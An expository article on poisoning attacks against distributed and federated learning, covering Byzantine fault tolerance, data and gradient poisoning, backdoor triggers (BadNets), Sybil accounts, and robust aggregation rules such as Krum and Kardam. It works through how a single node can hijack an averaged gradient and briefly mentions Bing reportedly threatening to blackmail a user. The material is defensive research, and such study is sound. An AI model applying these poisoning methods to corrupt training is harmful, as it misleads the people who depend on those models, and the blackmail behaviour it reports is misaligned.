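# Poisoning attacks on distributed learning and the reliability of online information

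## How many nodes train one model, and what poisoning means

In distributed learning, many contributors train a single machine-learning model at once. These contributors, called *nodes*, may be machines in a data centre, phones, user accounts or web pages. A poisoning attack is an attempt to corrupt what the model learns, usually by someone who controls some of the nodes. The subject has roots in computer security, where researchers asked early on what happens when spammers write part of a spam filter's training data, and in distributed computing, where engineers had long worried about machines that fail by sending nonsense. Poisoning can make online information less reliable because search engines, recommendation feeds and chatbots learn from material that strangers supply.

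### Parameters, loss and gradient

A model is a procedure with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Large models have billions of them. The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are on some set of data, and training is the search for parameters that make the loss small. The *gradient*, which guides that search, is a list of numbers, one per parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters therefore moves the model towards a smaller loss.

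For example, suppose a model has one parameter, $x$, its prediction of a film's star rating. Four nodes each hold one viewer's rating: 3, 4, 4 and 5. If the loss is the squared error, a node with rating $y$ has the gradient $2(x - y)$. Starting from $x = 2$, the four gradients are −2, −4, −4 and −6, and their average is −4. With a step size of 0.25, the prediction moves to $2 - 0.25 \times (-4) = 3$. The next two rounds move it to 3.5 and 3.75, and with more rounds it approaches 4, the mean of the ratings.

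Real systems do the same thing with much longer lists. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, set out one round of the standard arrangement, in which a central server coordinates $n$ nodes:

1. The server sends its current parameters, $x_t$, to every node.
2. Each node draws a sample from its share of the data and computes an estimate $V_i$ of the gradient on that sample.
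3. The server combines the estimates with an *aggregation rule* $F$, most often the plain average.
4. The server updates the model and starts again:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma_t \cdot F(V_1, \ldots, V_n)$$

Here $\gamma_t$ is the step size. Each estimate is noisy because it comes from a small sample, but the theory assumes that an honest node's estimates are right on average. It also assumes that the server is reliable.

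Training is shared among machines because computing gradients takes the most computation and is easy to split up, as *Garfield* (2020), a paper on software for this kind of training, explains. By 2012 Google was reportedly using 16,000 processors to train one image classifier. In a variant with no server, every machine keeps its own copy of the model, sends its gradient to the others and aggregates the gradients itself.

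### Four kinds of node

"Node" covers contributors that have rather little in common, and the differences matter for what an attacker can do.

| Node | Who controls it | What it contributes | Who computes the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre machine | The model's developer, or an intruder | Gradients | The machine itself |
| Phone in federated learning | Its owner, or software that has taken it over | Model updates | The phone |
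| Platform account | Whoever holds the login | Clicks, likes, flags, posts | The platform's machines |
| Web page | Whoever owns the site or can edit it | Text and images | The machines of a developer who has copied the page |

In federated learning, devices keep their data and send only model updates to a server. Wei and Liu (2024) write in *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* that the server picks a small percentage of the devices each round and sends them the current model. Each device trains the model on its own data and returns the changes, which the server aggregates. Privacy is the main appeal, but keeping the data on the devices also prevents the server from checking an update against the data that supposedly produced it.

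Accounts and web pages supply data, which somebody else's code turns into gradients. They do not send gradients themselves. The literature sometimes blurs this distinction. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *The Byzantine Generals' Problem, Poisoning, and Distributed Machine Learning* (2019), the computer scientist El Mahdi El Mhamdi, one of Blanchard's co-authors, speaks of people's behaviour on a video platform as generating gradients. His lecture slides, in *Robust Distributed Learning*, are more precise, saying that a social media account "can be abstracted as a worker". The abstraction is fair, since each account's activity does contribute to some gradient inside the company's machines, but it hides the restriction that an account can supply only data.

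In the film example, a hostile account can change its rating from 5 to 1, and training then settles on 3 stars instead of 4. A hostile phone can skip the rating and send +1000 instead of the correct −6. The model's guess then drops from 2 stars to about −60 in a single round, which no rating on the scale could cause.

### The Byzantine generals

Researchers call a node *Byzantine* if it may send anything, whether through fault or malice. The word comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about unreliable computers. The paper describes divisions of a Byzantine army camped around an enemy city. Their generals need a common plan, but they can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors.

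In the smallest hard case, a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. The paper requires that all loyal lieutenants carry out the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they carry out the commander's order.

Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports hearing "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. If the commander is the traitor, he gave the two lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 1 can't tell these cases apart because he receives the same two messages in both, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who hears "retreat" from the commander must retreat. So when the commander is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things, and the first guarantee fails.

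Adding generals does not help if the proportion of traitors stays the same. If a scheme let $3m$ generals cope with $m$ traitors, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of $m$ generals, since one traitor among the three would account for at most $m$ traitors in the imaginary army. But the three-general case has no solution, so coping with $m$ traitors takes at least $3m + 1$ generals. Lamport and colleagues gave a procedure that works at exactly that number. With four generals and one traitor, for instance, the three lieutenants swap reports and each follows the majority. An army with 100 generals can cope with at most 33 traitors.

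All this assumes that messages are unsigned, so a traitor can misreport what they say. If generals sign their orders and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, Lieutenant 2 can pass on the signed order he received. Two contradictory orders signed by the commander prove that the commander is a traitor, and the loyal generals can then agree no matter how many traitors there are.

Machine learning researchers borrowed the term "Byzantine" and its worst-case assumptions. In the model that Blanchard and colleagues use, the Byzantine nodes know the aggregation rule, see every honest node's gradient before choosing their own, and collude. The one-third limit does not automatically apply, because a trusted server that sends every node the same parameters prevents a Byzantine node from telling others conflicting things, as a traitorous general could. The server must still handle the bad gradients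 it receives. The same paper proposes a replacement for averaging that tolerates $f$ Byzantine nodes out of $n$ whenever $2f + 2 < n$, which is just under half.

Signatures do not carry over well either, because a signature proves which node sent a gradient but not whether the gradient is honest. Lamport and colleagues saw the equivalent difficulty with faulty sensors. Their procedures ensure that all processors use the same reading, but that reading may still be meaningless.

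### What counts as poisoning

The US standards agency NIST maintains a reference vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. Its current edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, defines poisoning as an adversarial attack during the training stage. An attacker can go about it in two main ways:

- *Data poisoning* changes or adds training data. It works against every kind of learning, and against all four kinds of node.
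- A *gradient attack* sends false gradients or updates in place of false data. The usual name is model poisoning, a term that Vassilev and colleagues also apply to tampering by suppliers of models and code.

In a *Sybil attack*, one attacker poses as many nodes, for example through fake accounts. This gives the attacker more nodes, but the attacker still has to decide what they contribute. The attack deserves its own name because the guarantees of many defences hold only while Byzantine nodes stay below some fraction of the total, and a Sybil attack lets an attacker raise that fraction by buying more nodes.

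Attacks also differ in aim. One attacker may want a model that ranks videos for searches to produce bad rankings for every search. Vassilev and colleagues call this an availability attack. It is the easiest kind to notice because ordinary accuracy measurements fall, and in federated learning it also tends to require a large share of the devices. Another attacker may want to change the results of a single search, such as one about a particular vaccine, and leave everything else working normally. Such targeted attacks barely change average accuracy and are notoriously difficult to defend against. An attack of intermediate scope affects a whole subpopulation of inputs, such as every search about vaccines.

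The third aim is a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first published example, BadNets in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then assigned any image with that patch to the attacker's chosen class. A backdoor is harder to exploit than other poisoning because somebody must also place the trigger in an input after training. The NIST vocabulary lists model poisoning as a fourth category next to these three, which confuses methods with aims, since a gradient attack can serve any of the three aims.

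*A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (Stern, Mason and Shepherd, 2004) describes a laboratory attack that poisoned a spam filter by adding common English words to spam. The filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that really were spam, fell from 0.85 to 0.67, so it rejected more legitimate mail. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, two years after this paper.

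Few poisoning attacks have been documented outside the laboratory. The best known is the one on Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users taught it to misbehave. At about that time, attackers also sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Both systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them after release, so the attackers did not have to find a way into the training process, which is the hard part.

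### Neighbouring problems

Two questions separate poisoning from the things people confuse it with. Did the model's parameters change? And did somebody mean to corrupt them?

*Evasion* fails the first test because the attacker alters an input to a finished model, as when marks on a stop sign cause a car's vision system to read it as a speed limit. *Prompt injection* also fails it. The attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, which works because such models receive instructions and data through the same channel. *Retrieval* of false pages, where a chatbot looks something up while answering and repeats what it finds, fails the test too, though usage is not settled and some researchers call planting such pages "knowledge poisoning".

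A chatbot can no longer fetch a false page once it is gone from the web and the search index, but a model that trained on the page keeps whatever it learned until someone corrects or retrains the model. A single false page can do damage through both search and training.

Accidental pollution fails the second test because there is no attacker. Jokes, honest mistakes and outdated pages get into training data and change parameters, but Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws out of their scope.

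### A sincere user who posts falsehoods

Suppose a user honestly believes that a safe vaccine is dangerous, shares videos that say so, and flags videos that deny it. This is not poisoning under the NIST definition, because the user is not an adversary. Research on Byzantine failures also covers unintentional ones. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) includes nodes that sabotage learning "either intentionally or inadvertently", and Blanchard and colleagues list stalled processes and skewed data as practical causes of Byzantine failure.

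Whether the believer sabotages anything depends on what the model is supposed to learn. Mathematically, a node is honest if its gradients are right on average for the loss that the server wants to reduce. If the platform trains its model to predict what people will watch, the believer's clicks are good data. If the loss measures medical accuracy, the same clicks push the model in the wrong direction. El Mhamdi takes the second view in his vaccine example in the Future of Life Institute interview, where he stipulates that a good search result is one that medical experts would accept. But the introduction to that interview describes existing platforms as maximising watch time, and the believer is an honest contributor to a system like that.

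It seems best to treat the sincere user as an honest node whose data differ from other people's. Such differences, called *heterogeneity*, make defence harder because gradients don't record intent, so a believer and a paid troll who click on the same videos contribute the same gradients.

The case is different if the believer got the falsehood from a propagandist who was counting on people to share it. The propagandist is an adversary, and if they meant to influence the model, they are poisoning its data through an honest person's account.

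## The argument that poisoned nodes threaten online information

El Mhamdi summarized the argument in a Future of Life Institute interview published in January 2019. A video platform learns from what people do on it and averages the resulting gradients, so a few very active accounts can shift its recommendations towards a falsehood. He argued that the attack works even if more than half of the people on the internet are honest, an assumption he called very optimistic.

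One of his examples was the search for vaccine advice, and the other was the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Some of the surviving students later campaigned for gun control, and people posted videos calling them "crisis actors", meaning performers who pose as victims. If the platform offers such a video to an honest viewer who looks up the shooting, the viewer will dislike or flag it, which makes the model less likely to show it for that search. People who are hyperactive on the topic have the opposite effect, and if the platform simply averages everyone's feedback, they can outweigh the honest viewers despite being far fewer.

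### Twenty accounts among two billion

El Mhamdi imagined 20 rogue accounts on a platform with two billion accounts. A dozen people in a house could run them by hand, without bots or hacking. They would gradually build each account's standing on some topic, then start pushing their message.

The interviewer, Lucas Perry, asked how 20 bad gradients could outweigh 10,000 good ones. El Mhamdi answered "the amplitude", meaning the size of each account's gradient. A single like produces a small update, while someone who also comments early, attracts many replies and posts a follow-up video produces a larger one. He compared such an account to a billionaire who walks into a room of academics earning a few thousand dollars each. The average jumps to a couple of hundred million, so an algorithm that relies on averages would estimate that the people in the room are millionaires.

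A billionaire can raise the average to $200 million only in a room of about five people. Among two billion academics, twenty billionaires would raise it by just ten dollars. The example shows that an average puts no limit on one member's influence, but 20 accounts would still need either enormous gradients or very few other contributors.

The case with little competition is the more realistic of the two, because most of the two billion users never come across a given video. In Perry's version, if each of the 10,000 honest viewers pushes with a strength of 1, each hostile account needs a strength of 500 to cancel them out. That seems high for an account that can only watch, click and post. On an obscure video with 100 honest viewers, a strength of 5 would be enough. Perry also asked whether other influential accounts would see the same video and push back. El Mhamdi replied by describing how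 attackers raise their amplitude, which doesn't really answer the question.

Still, he called the problem "very easy, tractable" compared with others in AI safety, because his group already had aggregation rules to replace the average. With one of them, training would keep $(N - F)/N$ of its usual speed, where $N$ is the number of nodes and $F$ the number of Byzantine ones. For 20 accounts among two billion, that is 99.999999%. He thought $F$ would stay small because platforms can stop anyone from creating millions of accounts overnight. But he conceded that these defences need an honest majority, which may not exist when the subject is vaccines, and suggested giving recognised experts more weight on that subject.

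### What the 2019 version leaves open

The first gap in the argument is that a platform doesn't have to let active accounts count for more. The amplitude effect does occur in some recommenders. Many of these represent each user and each item as a vector, or list of numbers, and predict a user's interest in an item from how well the two vectors match. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Unbalanced Interactions* (2022) explains that active users accumulate larger gradients, so their vectors grow longer, and that longer user vectors cause larger updates to the items those users interact with. The paper's remedy is to rescale every user's vector to length one during training.

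Similar corrections exist elsewhere. *InitGen* (2026), which describes a system that generates suggestions for an intelligent assistant, reports that highly active users could have a disproportionate influence on training. Reducing that imbalance raised the share of suggestions that people clicked from 1.06% to 1.12%. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) describes an adjustable setting, $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ every user supplies the same number of training samples, and at $\alpha = 1$ the number matches the user's activity. The paper's aim was to give some active users more weight, because their unusual tastes help the system recommend less popular items. Engineers therefore choose how much each account counts, and they have ordinary commercial reasons to give active users either more weight or less.

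YouTube's engineers had made that choice before the interview. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a system in which one neural network narrows millions of videos to a few hundred candidates and a second ranks them. The engineers trained the first network on a fixed number of examples per user so that a small group of highly active users would not dominate the loss. They also trained it on completed watches instead of likes, so an early comment with many replies would not have increased an account's gradient.

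That seems to me a serious problem for the example of the 20 accounts, which would make up one hundred-millionth of such a loss.

However, Covington and Adams describe the cap only for the candidate network, and their account is a decade old. The cap also doesn't stop an attacker who opens more accounts, or whose popular comments persuade real people to watch, since those people contribute gradients of their own.

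YouTube also relies on more than behaviour. In 2019 it announced that it would recommend fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, with human evaluators helping to train the system. But the change did not affect search results, and both of El Mhamdi's examples begin with a search.

El Mhamdi pointed out the second gap himself. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said "we don't know" when asked how a platform weights activity, and later added that academics "could only speculate" about what can go wrong inside these companies. His group worked with public datasets and models. He reported that a tiny fraction of contributors could make a film recommender show the most depressed viewer the film most likely to trigger suicidal thoughts. That is evidence about recommenders that researchers can download, which may lack the protections of commercial systems. Outsiders also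 struggle to observe commercial systems from the user's side, partly because, as Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* explains, YouTube's recommendations are highly personalised.

### The broader version

Three years later, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) took a much darker tone. In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, revised in 2023, they argue that no large model can be both highly accurate and secure. Their argument covers language models, search engines and recommenders, and they worry about leaks of private data as well as poisoning.

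Differences among honest nodes' data account for much of the change. The authors accept that an honest majority is enough for secure learning if every honest node has plenty of data of the same kind. But people asked to complete the phrase "vaccines are" will write very different things, and a hostile contribution can hide among them. The authors adapt a theorem showing that the error an attacker can force grows as honest nodes disagree more.

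They also argue that developers can't easily avoid strangers' data. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, and all books together have perhaps 10 trillion. A billion people who each write a page a day would produce about 1,000 trillion words in a decade, a hundred times as many as in all books. In the training data of Google's Pathways Language Model, social media conversations made up 50%, web pages 27%, books 13% and Wikipedia 4%.

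They think disinformation campaigns attract far more investment than public-interest information and so produce far more text and video. A search or recommendation model that learns from the web may then learn more from the campaigns, even if its design is robust. They add that if 1% of YouTube's billions of daily recommendations concern vaccination, climate change or mental health, tens of millions a day could endanger lives, but that figure counts all recommendations on these topics, and most of them could be sound.

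Testing may miss bad results. The paper cites a finding that YouTube searches for "climate change" returned scientific videos, while searches for "climate manipulation" returned largely unscientific ones. An auditor who tried only the first phrase would conclude that the results were reliable.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues stress how many people conversational systems can reach. Microsoft's chatbot Xiaoice reportedly had 660 million users in China, and its operators had to take it down after it reportedly said it dreamed of travelling to the United States. Microsoft's New Bing reportedly threatened to blackmail a user. These incidents show that a chatbot can misbehave in front of a very large audience, but they don't trace either incident to poisoning. Their scenario for phone keyboards, which learn to complete what people type, is mainly about privacy.

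The paper ends by calling for a moratorium on the large-scale deployment and commercialisation of large AI models. The moratorium would extend to any high-dimensional model that learns mostly from varied user data, which seems to include YouTube's recommender. The paper particularly objects to rushed deployment. It argues that regulators should presume that large models break the law until developers show otherwise, as with aircraft and medicines, and should require certification before sale.

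El Mhamdi worked part-time at Google when he wrote the paper. According to a 2023 New York Times article reprinted by Communications Today, in January 2022 the company refused to let him publish it and asked for substantial changes. He released it through École Polytechnique instead, and later resigned, citing "research censorship" among his reasons. The dispute illustrates how much control companies have over research by the people best placed to study their systems, though it has no bearing on whether the theorems are right.

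### Five premises

Put together, the two versions rest on five premises:

1. Systems that shape what people read learn from strangers.
2. These systems combine contributions in such a way that a small minority can move the result.
3. Known defences fail or cost accuracy when honest contributions differ widely.
4. Attackers can obtain enough nodes cheaply.
5. The effects are wide and lasting enough to make sources unreliable.

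The easiest premise to support is that major systems learn from strangers. YouTube lists click-through rates, viewing time, likes and surveys among the signals behind its recommendations, and Brookings reports that recommendations drive about 70% of views on the site. A major system that learned only from vetted sources or paid evaluators would be evidence against the premise. YouTube's use of evaluators is partial evidence of this kind.

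The premise that a small minority of accounts can change what other people see is harder to establish. The best evidence would be an experiment in which a few accounts did so on a working platform or a realistic copy of one. Caps on each account's weight and aggregation rules that ignore extreme gradients count against the premise. The size of the minority also matters, since an attack that needs 1% of two billion accounts needs 20 million of them.

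A proof that covers every possible aggregation rule would support the premise about defences more strongly than a list of broken rules. A defence that worked on realistically varied data with little loss of accuracy would count against the premise, as would evidence that attackers in practice cannot send the contributions that the proofs allow. Even if the premise is false, a platform that uses no defence can be vulnerable.

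Whether nodes are cheap depends on how many fake accounts survive and for how long. El-Mhamdi and colleagues write that Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. That figure shows that people create and Facebook catches fake accounts on a vast scale, but it doesn't include the ones Facebook missed. Niculae, Bonciu and Tudorașcu-Dobre (2025) argue that fake engagement now influences politics. Low prices for established accounts would support the premise that nodes are cheap, while quick removal or expensive identity checks would weaken it.

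The 2019 version of the argument depends on this premise more than the 2023 version does. In 2019 El Mhamdi thought that mass account creation was largely under control, so his argument required each account to be very powerful. By 2023 he and his co-authors expected generative AI to make fake accounts so easy to run that poisoners might no longer be a minority. If they are right, capping each account's weight will not be enough.

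The last premise is about people as well as models. Researchers would support it by finding that poisoning had changed answers on many topics, that the changes outlasted the attack, and that readers had no easy way to notice. Quick corrections or effects limited to a few obscure searches would count against it. Finding falsehoods in a feed or a chatbot's answers would not be enough to support it, because they can get there without an attacker.

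## Why one node can steer an average, and rules that prevent it

If a server averages the gradients it receives, a minority of one can control the result. Blanchard and colleagues prove this for every *linear combination*, meaning any rule that multiplies each gradient by a fixed non-zero weight and adds up the products:

$$F(V_1, \ldots, V_n) = \lambda_1 V_1 + \cdots + \lambda_n V_n$$

In the plain average, every weight is $1/n$. Suppose node $n$ is Byzantine and its owner wants the server to use some vector $U$. The node sends

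$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \lambda_1 V_1 - \cdots - \lambda_{n-1} V_{n-1}\right)$$

When the server multiplies this by $\lambda_n$ and adds the other terms, the honest gradients cancel and only $U$ is left.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and five nodes. The honest nodes A, B, C and D send the gradients (1, 5), (2, 3), (4, 2) and (5, 2), which average to (3, 3). An attacker controls node E and wants the server to use the opposite, (−3, −3). The five gradients must therefore add up to (−15, −15). The honest ones add up to (12, 12), so E sends (−27, −27). Each small step now raises the loss by about as much as the honest average would have lowered it.

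Giving E a smaller weight doesn't help, because the attacker can compensate by sending a longer vector. A weight of zero would work, but the server doesn't know which node is malicious. The attacker needs to see the honest gradients to make the average exactly $U$. Without them, the attacker could still dominate the average by sending a very large vector.

### Why Byzantine agreement does not help

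Engineers usually protect a computation from faulty machines by having several machines repeat it and agree on the result. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this works poorly for machine learning. If the machines agree on which data to use, each of them has to do all the work, which defeats the purpose of sharing it. If they agree only on an update, they cannot check that anyone computed it from real data.

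A more closely related problem is *multidimensional approximate agreement*. Each node starts with a list of $d$ numbers, and the honest nodes must end up with nearly identical lists. Their final lists must also lie in the *convex hull* of their starting lists, which is the set of all weighted averages of those lists with non-negative weights that add up to one. For points on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

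Mendes and Herlihy solved this problem in 2013, and Vaidya and Garg independently found the same limits that year in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*. With $f$ Byzantine nodes and messages that can take arbitrarily long, approximate agreement requires at least $(d+2)f + 1$ nodes. If messages arrive on schedule, exact agreement requires at least $(d+1)f + 1$ or $3f + 1$ nodes, whichever is larger.

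A triangle shows why the number of nodes needed depends on $d$. Suppose nodes A, B and C each hold one corner, and any one of them may be lying. If C is the liar, the result must be on the side joining A and B, and the same applies to the other two pairs. Since any of the three could be the liar, the result must be on all three sides at once, which is impossible. The same problem arises in $d$ dimensions with $d + 1$ corners, so tolerating one liar requires at least $d + 2$ nodes.

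El Mhamdi notes in his slides that models can have $10^{10}$ parameters. Such a model would need more than ten billion nodes to withstand a single bad one. This requirement is inherent in the problem, so no procedure can avoid it.

Mendes and Herlihy's method also requires too much computation when there are many parameters. El Mhamdi estimates that it takes around $n^d$ steps, which is about 95 trillion for five nodes and 20 parameters. The method was meant for tasks like getting robots to meet, where $d$ is 2 or 3. Dotan, Stern and Zohar (2022), in *Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement*, reduced the computation per round to a polynomial amount for a variant of the problem in which nodes can check whether an input is valid. Their protocol works in any dimension if fewer than a third of the nodes are bad.

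Another option is to relax the convex hull requirement. *Improved Solutions for Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Centroid Computation* (2023) accepts any result inside the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains the honest points. This approach also works when just under a third of the nodes are bad, in any dimension. The paper also shows that earlier methods for picking a point guaranteed to be in the hull can land arbitrarily far from the average, relative to the best achievable error. This is a problem for training, which needs a result close to the average.

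### What gradient descent offers instead

A trusted server removes the need for agreement among the nodes. It only has to find a direction that reduces the loss. If $g$ is the true gradient of the loss $Q$ and the server takes a small step along $-F$, then

$$Q(x - \gamma F) \approx Q(x) - \gamma \langle F, g \rangle$$

where $\langle F, g \rangle$ is the inner product, which is positive whenever the angle between $F$ and $g$ is less than 90 degrees. Any such $F$ makes progress. A poor step is also not final, because in the next round the honest nodes compute fresh gradients from wherever the model has landed.

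Blanchard and colleagues turned this into a definition. A rule is $(\alpha, f)$-Byzantine resilient if, whatever $f$ Byzantine nodes send, its expected output satisfies

$$\langle \mathbb{E}F, g \rangle \geq (1 - \sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2 > 0$$

and the output doesn't vary much more wildly than an honest gradient would. More recent work usually bounds the distance between the rule's output and the honest average. According to *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), that bound depends on how much honest nodes differ and on what proportion of the nodes are Byzantine.

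### Medians and trimmed means

The *coordinate-wise median* treats each parameter separately and returns the middle value:

$$F_k = \mathrm{median}(V_{1,k}, \ldots, V_{n,k})$$

In the example, the sorted first coordinates are −27, 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the sorted second coordinates are −27, 2, 2, 3 and 5. The median is therefore (2, 2), and it would be the same if E had sent minus a million.

The *trimmed mean* drops the largest and smallest values of each coordinate and averages the rest. If it drops a fraction $\beta$ at each end and $U_k$ is the set of remaining values, then

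$$F_k = \frac{1}{(1 - 2\beta)n} \sum_{v \in U_k} v$$

With $\beta = 1/5$, it drops −27 and 5 from both lists and returns (2.33, 2.33).

Both results point in exactly the right direction, although they are shorter than (3, 3). They also lie outside the convex hull of the honest gradients, which can happen when a rule handles each coordinate separately. Vaidya and Garg give an example in which three honest nodes hold the probability vectors (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). Separate agreement on each coordinate could yield (1/6, 1/6, 1/6), which sums to 1/2. This result is invalid because probabilities must sum to 1, a constraint that doesn't apply to gradients.

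*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) works out how accurate these two rules can be. Suppose each of $n$ nodes has $N$ examples and a fraction $\alpha$ of the nodes are Byzantine. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error with the trimmed mean is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

which is the best possible order. The median adds a term of $1/N$ but needs weaker assumptions. Recruiting more nodes shrinks only the term $1/\sqrt{nN}$. If the Byzantine fraction stays the same, the damage it does shrinks only when each node has more data.

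The *geometric median* treats each gradient as a whole. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients:

$$F = \arg\min_{z} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|z - V_i\|$$

In the example, the geometric median is (2, 3), which is B's gradient. Its total distance to the five gradients is 49.4, compared with 49.9 for the honest average. The ordinary average minimises the sum of *squared* distances, so a gradient pulls harder on it the further away it is. The geometric median minimises the sum of plain distances, so every gradient pulls equally hard, and moving E ten times further out would not move the median. It has no general formula, so a computer has to search for it. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) proves that a training method based on the geometric median works as long as the Byzantine share is below one half by some fixed margin.

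### Krum

The server could instead pick the submitted gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding nodes can defeat this rule. Suppose an attacker adds two nodes to A, B, C and D. One sends (−102, −102) and the other sends (−18, −18), which is the average of all six gradients. Since no point has a smaller total squared distance to the six gradients than their average, the server picks (−18, −18).

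Their rule, Krum, takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire. It ignores distant gradients when it scores each candidate:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|V_i - V_j\|^2$$

Here $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ gradients nearest to $V_i$. Krum returns the gradient with the lowest score. With five nodes and $f = 1$, each score covers two neighbours.

| Node | Gradient | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
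|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 5) | 5 and 18 | 23 |
| B | (2, 3) | 5 and 5 | 10 |
| C | (4, 2) | 1 and 5 | 6 |
| D | (5, 2) | 1 and 10 | 11 |
| E | (−27, −27) | 1,741 and 1,802 | 3,543 |

Krum therefore returns C's gradient, (4, 2).

A Byzantine gradient can still be selected, but only if it is close to honest ones. At most $f$ of a candidate's $n - f - 2$ neighbours are Byzantine, so at least $n - 2f - 2$ are honest. This is at least one when $2f + 2 < n$, the condition the proof requires. Each honest gradient also has $f + 1$ non-neighbours, at least one of which is honest, so even its Byzantine neighbours are no further away than some honest gradient. A Byzantine gradient must score at least as well as the honest ones to be selected, so it can't be far from them either.

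The theorem needs one more condition, which is that the noise is small compared with the gradient. Let $s$ be the typical distance between an honest node's estimate and the true gradient $g$. Krum is resilient if $\eta s < \|g\|$, where

$$\eta^2 = 2(n-f) + \frac{2f\,[(f+1)(n-f-1) - 1]}{n-2f-2}$$

The angle in the definition then satisfies $\sin\alpha = \eta s / \|g\|$. For five nodes and one Byzantine node, $\eta$ is about 4.2. If (3, 3) is the true gradient, the honest estimates lie at a typical distance of 2 from it. The theorem requires a gradient longer than 8.5, but this one has a length of 4.2. Krum gave a sensible answer in the example, but the theorem did not guarantee it. The guarantee would apply if each node computed its gradient from more than four times as many examples.

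Near a minimum the true gradient shrinks while the noise remains, so the condition eventually fails for any fixed sample size. Krum's convergence theorem therefore guarantees only that training reaches a region where the loss is almost flat, not that it finds the best parameters. The noise $s$ also tends to grow with the square root of the number of parameters, which makes the guarantee harder to obtain for large models.

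Practitioners generally prefer Multi-Krum, which averages the $m$ gradients with the lowest scores. With $m = 4$, it would drop E and return (3, 3). In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, nine years after Krum appeared. They measure a rule by the largest possible ratio of its squared error to the variance of the honest gradients. No rule can get this ratio below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 0.125 for 100 nodes with 10 Byzantine ones. In that case, their bounds put the ratio between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum with $m = 90$. These bounds use a version of the score that counts one more neighbour.

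### Kardam and late gradients

All these rules require the server to collect a set of gradients before it updates the model, so one phone on a bad connection can delay everyone. In *asynchronous* training, the server applies each gradient as it arrives, so it has no set to compare. A slow but honest node may also send a gradient computed from outdated parameters, which can look as odd as a hostile one.

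Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) prove in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* that a single Byzantine node can defeat any method if honest nodes can be arbitrarily late and the server accepts any number of gradients in a row from one node. The attacker only has to be faster than every other node, because the server then receives gradients only from the attacker.

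Their method, Kardam, deals with this in three steps. The main one is a filter on how fast each node's gradient changes as the model changes:

$$\hat{K} = \frac{\|g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{old}}\|}{\|x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}}\|}$$

On a smooth loss, a small change in the parameters can't change the gradient very much. A node's rate is the size of the change in its gradient divided by the size of the change in the parameters. In the film-rating example from the start, an honest node's gradient is $2(x - y)$, so its rate is always 2. When the prediction moves from 2 stars to 3, the gradient of the node with a 5-star rating goes from −6 to −4. A hostile phone that goes from −6 to +1000 over the same step has a rate of 1,006. The server accepts a gradient only if its rate is no higher than the $(n - f)$th lowest of the $n$ nodes' rates.

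A second filter limits how often nodes can contribute, so that honest nodes supply at least $f + 1$ of any $2f + 1$ consecutive accepted gradients. Finally, Kardam shrinks late gradients. If the model has changed $\tau$ times since a node received its copy, the server might multiply that node's gradient by $1/(1+\tau)$.

The rate filter discards some honest updates. Damaskinos and colleagues prove that the share of updates that are both honest and accepted by this filter lies between $(n-2f)/(n-f)$ and $(n-f)/n$. With ten nodes and $f = 3$, that is between 57% and 70%. The upper figure applies when nobody attacks. In their experiments without attackers, Kardam discarded 27.9% or 19.6% of gradients, depending on how strongly it scaled down late ones.

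Kardam's results against attacks are mixed. When three of ten nodes sent their gradients multiplied by −10, it caught every hostile gradient. But in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020), it failed against two kinds of attack, and under one of them it discarded honest gradients about as often as hostile ones. These failures may not contradict the theorem, which assumes that gradients are large compared with their noise, but they suggest that the assumption matters in practice. El Mhamdi says in his slides that experiments can prove a system vulnerable but can't prove it resilient.

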